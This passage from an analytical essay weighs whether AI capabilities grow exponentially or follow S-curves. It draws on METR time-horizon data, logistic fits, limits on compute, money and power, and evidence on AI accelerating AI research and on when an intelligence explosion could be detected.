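Jin and colleagues put the midpoint for the number of AI papers at a similar date, around the end of 2024. Their results for separate fields are less convincing, because they place the midpoint for language research in early 2022, months before ChatGPT set off the boom in that field.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used a much better measure of ability, METR's own time horizons for 15 leading models. A logistic curve fitted to these horizons had its midpoint on 6 June 2025 and an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

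That comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. A 10 percent error is a fraction of a minute for GPT-4 but about 17 minutes for a model from late 2025, so the last few models dominate a comparison in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they only want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

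The S-curve has already failed as a forecast. METR estimated time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes for the models released on either side of the curve's midpoint, so the ceiling should be about twice that, or around 200 minutes. METR's later estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, almost five times the ceiling. Estimates of such long horizons are unreliable, but they are probably not wrong by a factor of five.

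Ge and colleagues' main proposal is a product of two S-curves, one for the basic model, with its midpoint in November 2024, and one for reasoning, with its midpoint in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR reported exponential gains in its November update, which is evidence against the proposal, although a new set of tasks makes the comparison less direct.

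Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about technologies that multiply each other's effects. If each technology follows its own S-curve, overall ability grows exponentially at first. The percentage growth rate then falls step by step as each technology reaches its midpoint, until overall ability levels off. This gives mathematical form to the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis over successive technologies. However, the theorem assumes a fixed list of technologies, while Kurzweil claims that engineers keep adding to the list. Ge and colleagues accept that their data can't show whether another breakthrough like reasoning will come.

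METR rejects logistic fits because it sees no slowdown in the data, and because a ceiling estimated from the early part of an S-curve is very uncertain, as Modis and Debecker had shown in a simulation. That uncertainty is an equally good reason not to rule out a nearby ceiling.

### What the error bars can hide

Modis expected everybody to notice the difference once an exponential exceeded its S-curve by 15 percent, which happens at 13 percent penetration. METR's margins of error are far too wide to show a gap that small. At penetration p, the exponential is 1/(1 − p) times as high as the S-curve that started along it. The last column of the table shows the penetration an S-curve could reach before that exponential leaves the 95 percent interval around a model's horizon.

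| Model | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval | Penetration before the exponential leaves the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 | 43% |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 | 56% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, a 15 percent excess would be the difference between 320 and 368 minutes, well within the interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Based on Claude Opus 4.5's result alone, growth could be past the midpoint of an S-curve and still look exponential.

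Using several models gives a more precise estimate of the trend than using one, but the gain is smaller than it would be if each model were evaluated on different tests. An error in the estimated length of the longest tasks would mainly affect the results for the newest models and could bend the end of the curve up or down.

The blind spot doesn't last long, though. At a doubling time of 89 days, growth takes about nine months to go from 13 to 56 percent of its ceiling. World population or oil production would take decades to cover the same range. A plateau in AI should therefore become obvious within a year or so of starting, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

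### How long the inputs can grow

Limits on data and chips could also cap AI progress. Jin and colleagues fitted S-curves to the number of Internet users, who produce training data, and to the average number of transistors in new graphics chips. Both curves approach saturation after 2035. Neither is a firm limit on AI, because a company that can't buy denser chips can buy more of them, and models can learn from problems that a computer generates and checks.

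Limits on money and electricity are harder to avoid. At its recent doubling time of seven months, the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. If computing per dollar and per watt each double every two years, spending and power use must grow 2.3-fold a year to keep up. Spending that started at $100 billion a year would exceed the world economy's present output of more than $110 trillion in a little over eight years. AI computers that started at 10 gigawatts would, in about seven years, need all the electricity the world now generates. Higher starting figures bring these dates closer. Even if efficiency doubled every year, growth would reach these limits in 12 to 14 years.

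The recent growth in computing power can hardly last another decade, because investors would stop funding it well before AI absorbed the whole economy. Modis is right that this exponential growth has to end. The exception would be if AI made the economy grow explosively, because the limits would then rise along with the spending.

Slower growth in computing would not stop progress by itself. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that rate held and the stock of computers stopped growing, the combined gain from computing and better methods would fall from about 20-fold to sixfold a year, so progress would slow but not plateau. The rate might not hold, because researchers need computers to find better methods, as the dispute over software research showed.

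### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A shortage of computers or people would matter less if AI systems were making research faster. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents, which program on their own, were running for 3.1 workdays for each workday of a human employee. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* but caution that it measures activity, not effective research effort. OpenAI also noted in its report that computing power had grown too and that people still had to steer the work.

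Counting results is also an imperfect way to measure progress. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. The manuscripts differ enormously in importance, as do Huebner's events and American patents, and someone has to check them before others can build on them.

METR has come closest to measuring the speed of progress itself. In September METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated the company's research, or would now do so. In November it published a longer study, based on unusually deep access to the company. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the study found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024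 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The September estimate had been at least 1.5 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

This is the best evidence so far for the feedback claim, but the lower end of the range would be a modest change. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the conclusion that none was in sight. The cause is harder to establish than the speed, because more money and computers would also have sped up the company's progress, even without any help from AI.

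The result also relies partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Companies have their best models for some time before the public does. If a series includes internal models only for recent years, its last points move to earlier dates and the line looks steeper. A fair comparison therefore requires internal models from the earlier years too.

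The technology writer Ramez Naam reads the evidence from inside the companies very differently. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google about the tasks their employees give to AI, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend.

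The gap in level is not surprising. METR expects systems to do worse on messy work than on its own well-defined tasks, and has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The slower growth matters more because it suggests that gains on tests carry over only partly to research. But employees choose what to delegate, and they hand over harder and vaguer work as systems improve. Li and colleagues mention that OpenAI saw this. The measured success rate could then stay flat even while the systems got much better. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend.

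METR and Naam could both be right, since METR measured how fast new models improve, largely on benchmarks, and Naam looked at how much work models can finish alone. AI can speed up research by running more experiments under human direction even if it cannot carry out a long project, and a one-time doubling of speed is not an explosion.

### How soon anyone could detect an explosion

Acceleration is as hard to recognise early as a plateau. Li and colleagues modelled AI progress as a series of separate improvements at random intervals and asked how many an observer must see to tell a steady rate from a rising one. Their formula for the minimum is approximately

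n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3),

where z depends on the accepted risk of error and ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next.

With an illustrative feedback strength and a 5 percent risk of error, an observer would need to see about 29 improvements of 10 percent each, which together would improve the technology about 16-fold. In the same example, the model reaches infinity after an average of 17 months, and the 29 improvements take up the first 11. With steps of 1 percent, the observer would need to see 129 improvements, but these would take only six to seven months.

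Real observers would take longer, because the formula assumes they see every improvement and know the original rate. Li and colleagues stress that the numbers are not forecasts. They also show that even a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents the model from reaching infinity. Growth then follows a double exponential, the type of curve Kurzweil proposed in 2001.

### The forecasters' record

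Sceptics have so far predicted the speed of progress badly. The predicted plateau at about 200 minutes never came. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued against predictions of catastrophe partly because nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement in the 60 years since Good's paper. He was describing the record from 2023 to 2025, and METR's finding a year later makes that record a poor guide. The finding doesn't refute him, because a twofold acceleration over one year may not last.

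People who take the intelligence explosion seriously also underestimated the pace. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

How accurate the boldest forecasts have been so far depends on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes automated research leading to superhuman AI within a few years. Mowshowitz considers the twofold acceleration several months ahead of that scenario, whereas Naam finds that the systems are far behind it on real research tasks.

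METR's trend also implies a date that can be checked fairly soon. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* calculated that, at the faster rate since 2024, AI systems would be able to complete a month of software work, or 167 hours, by the end of 2027. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, they would reach 167 hours in March 2027 if the length doubled every 89 days, or in March 2028 at the old rate of every 196.5 days. If no system has reached 167 hours by the spring of 2028, growth will have been slower than it was before the acceleration.
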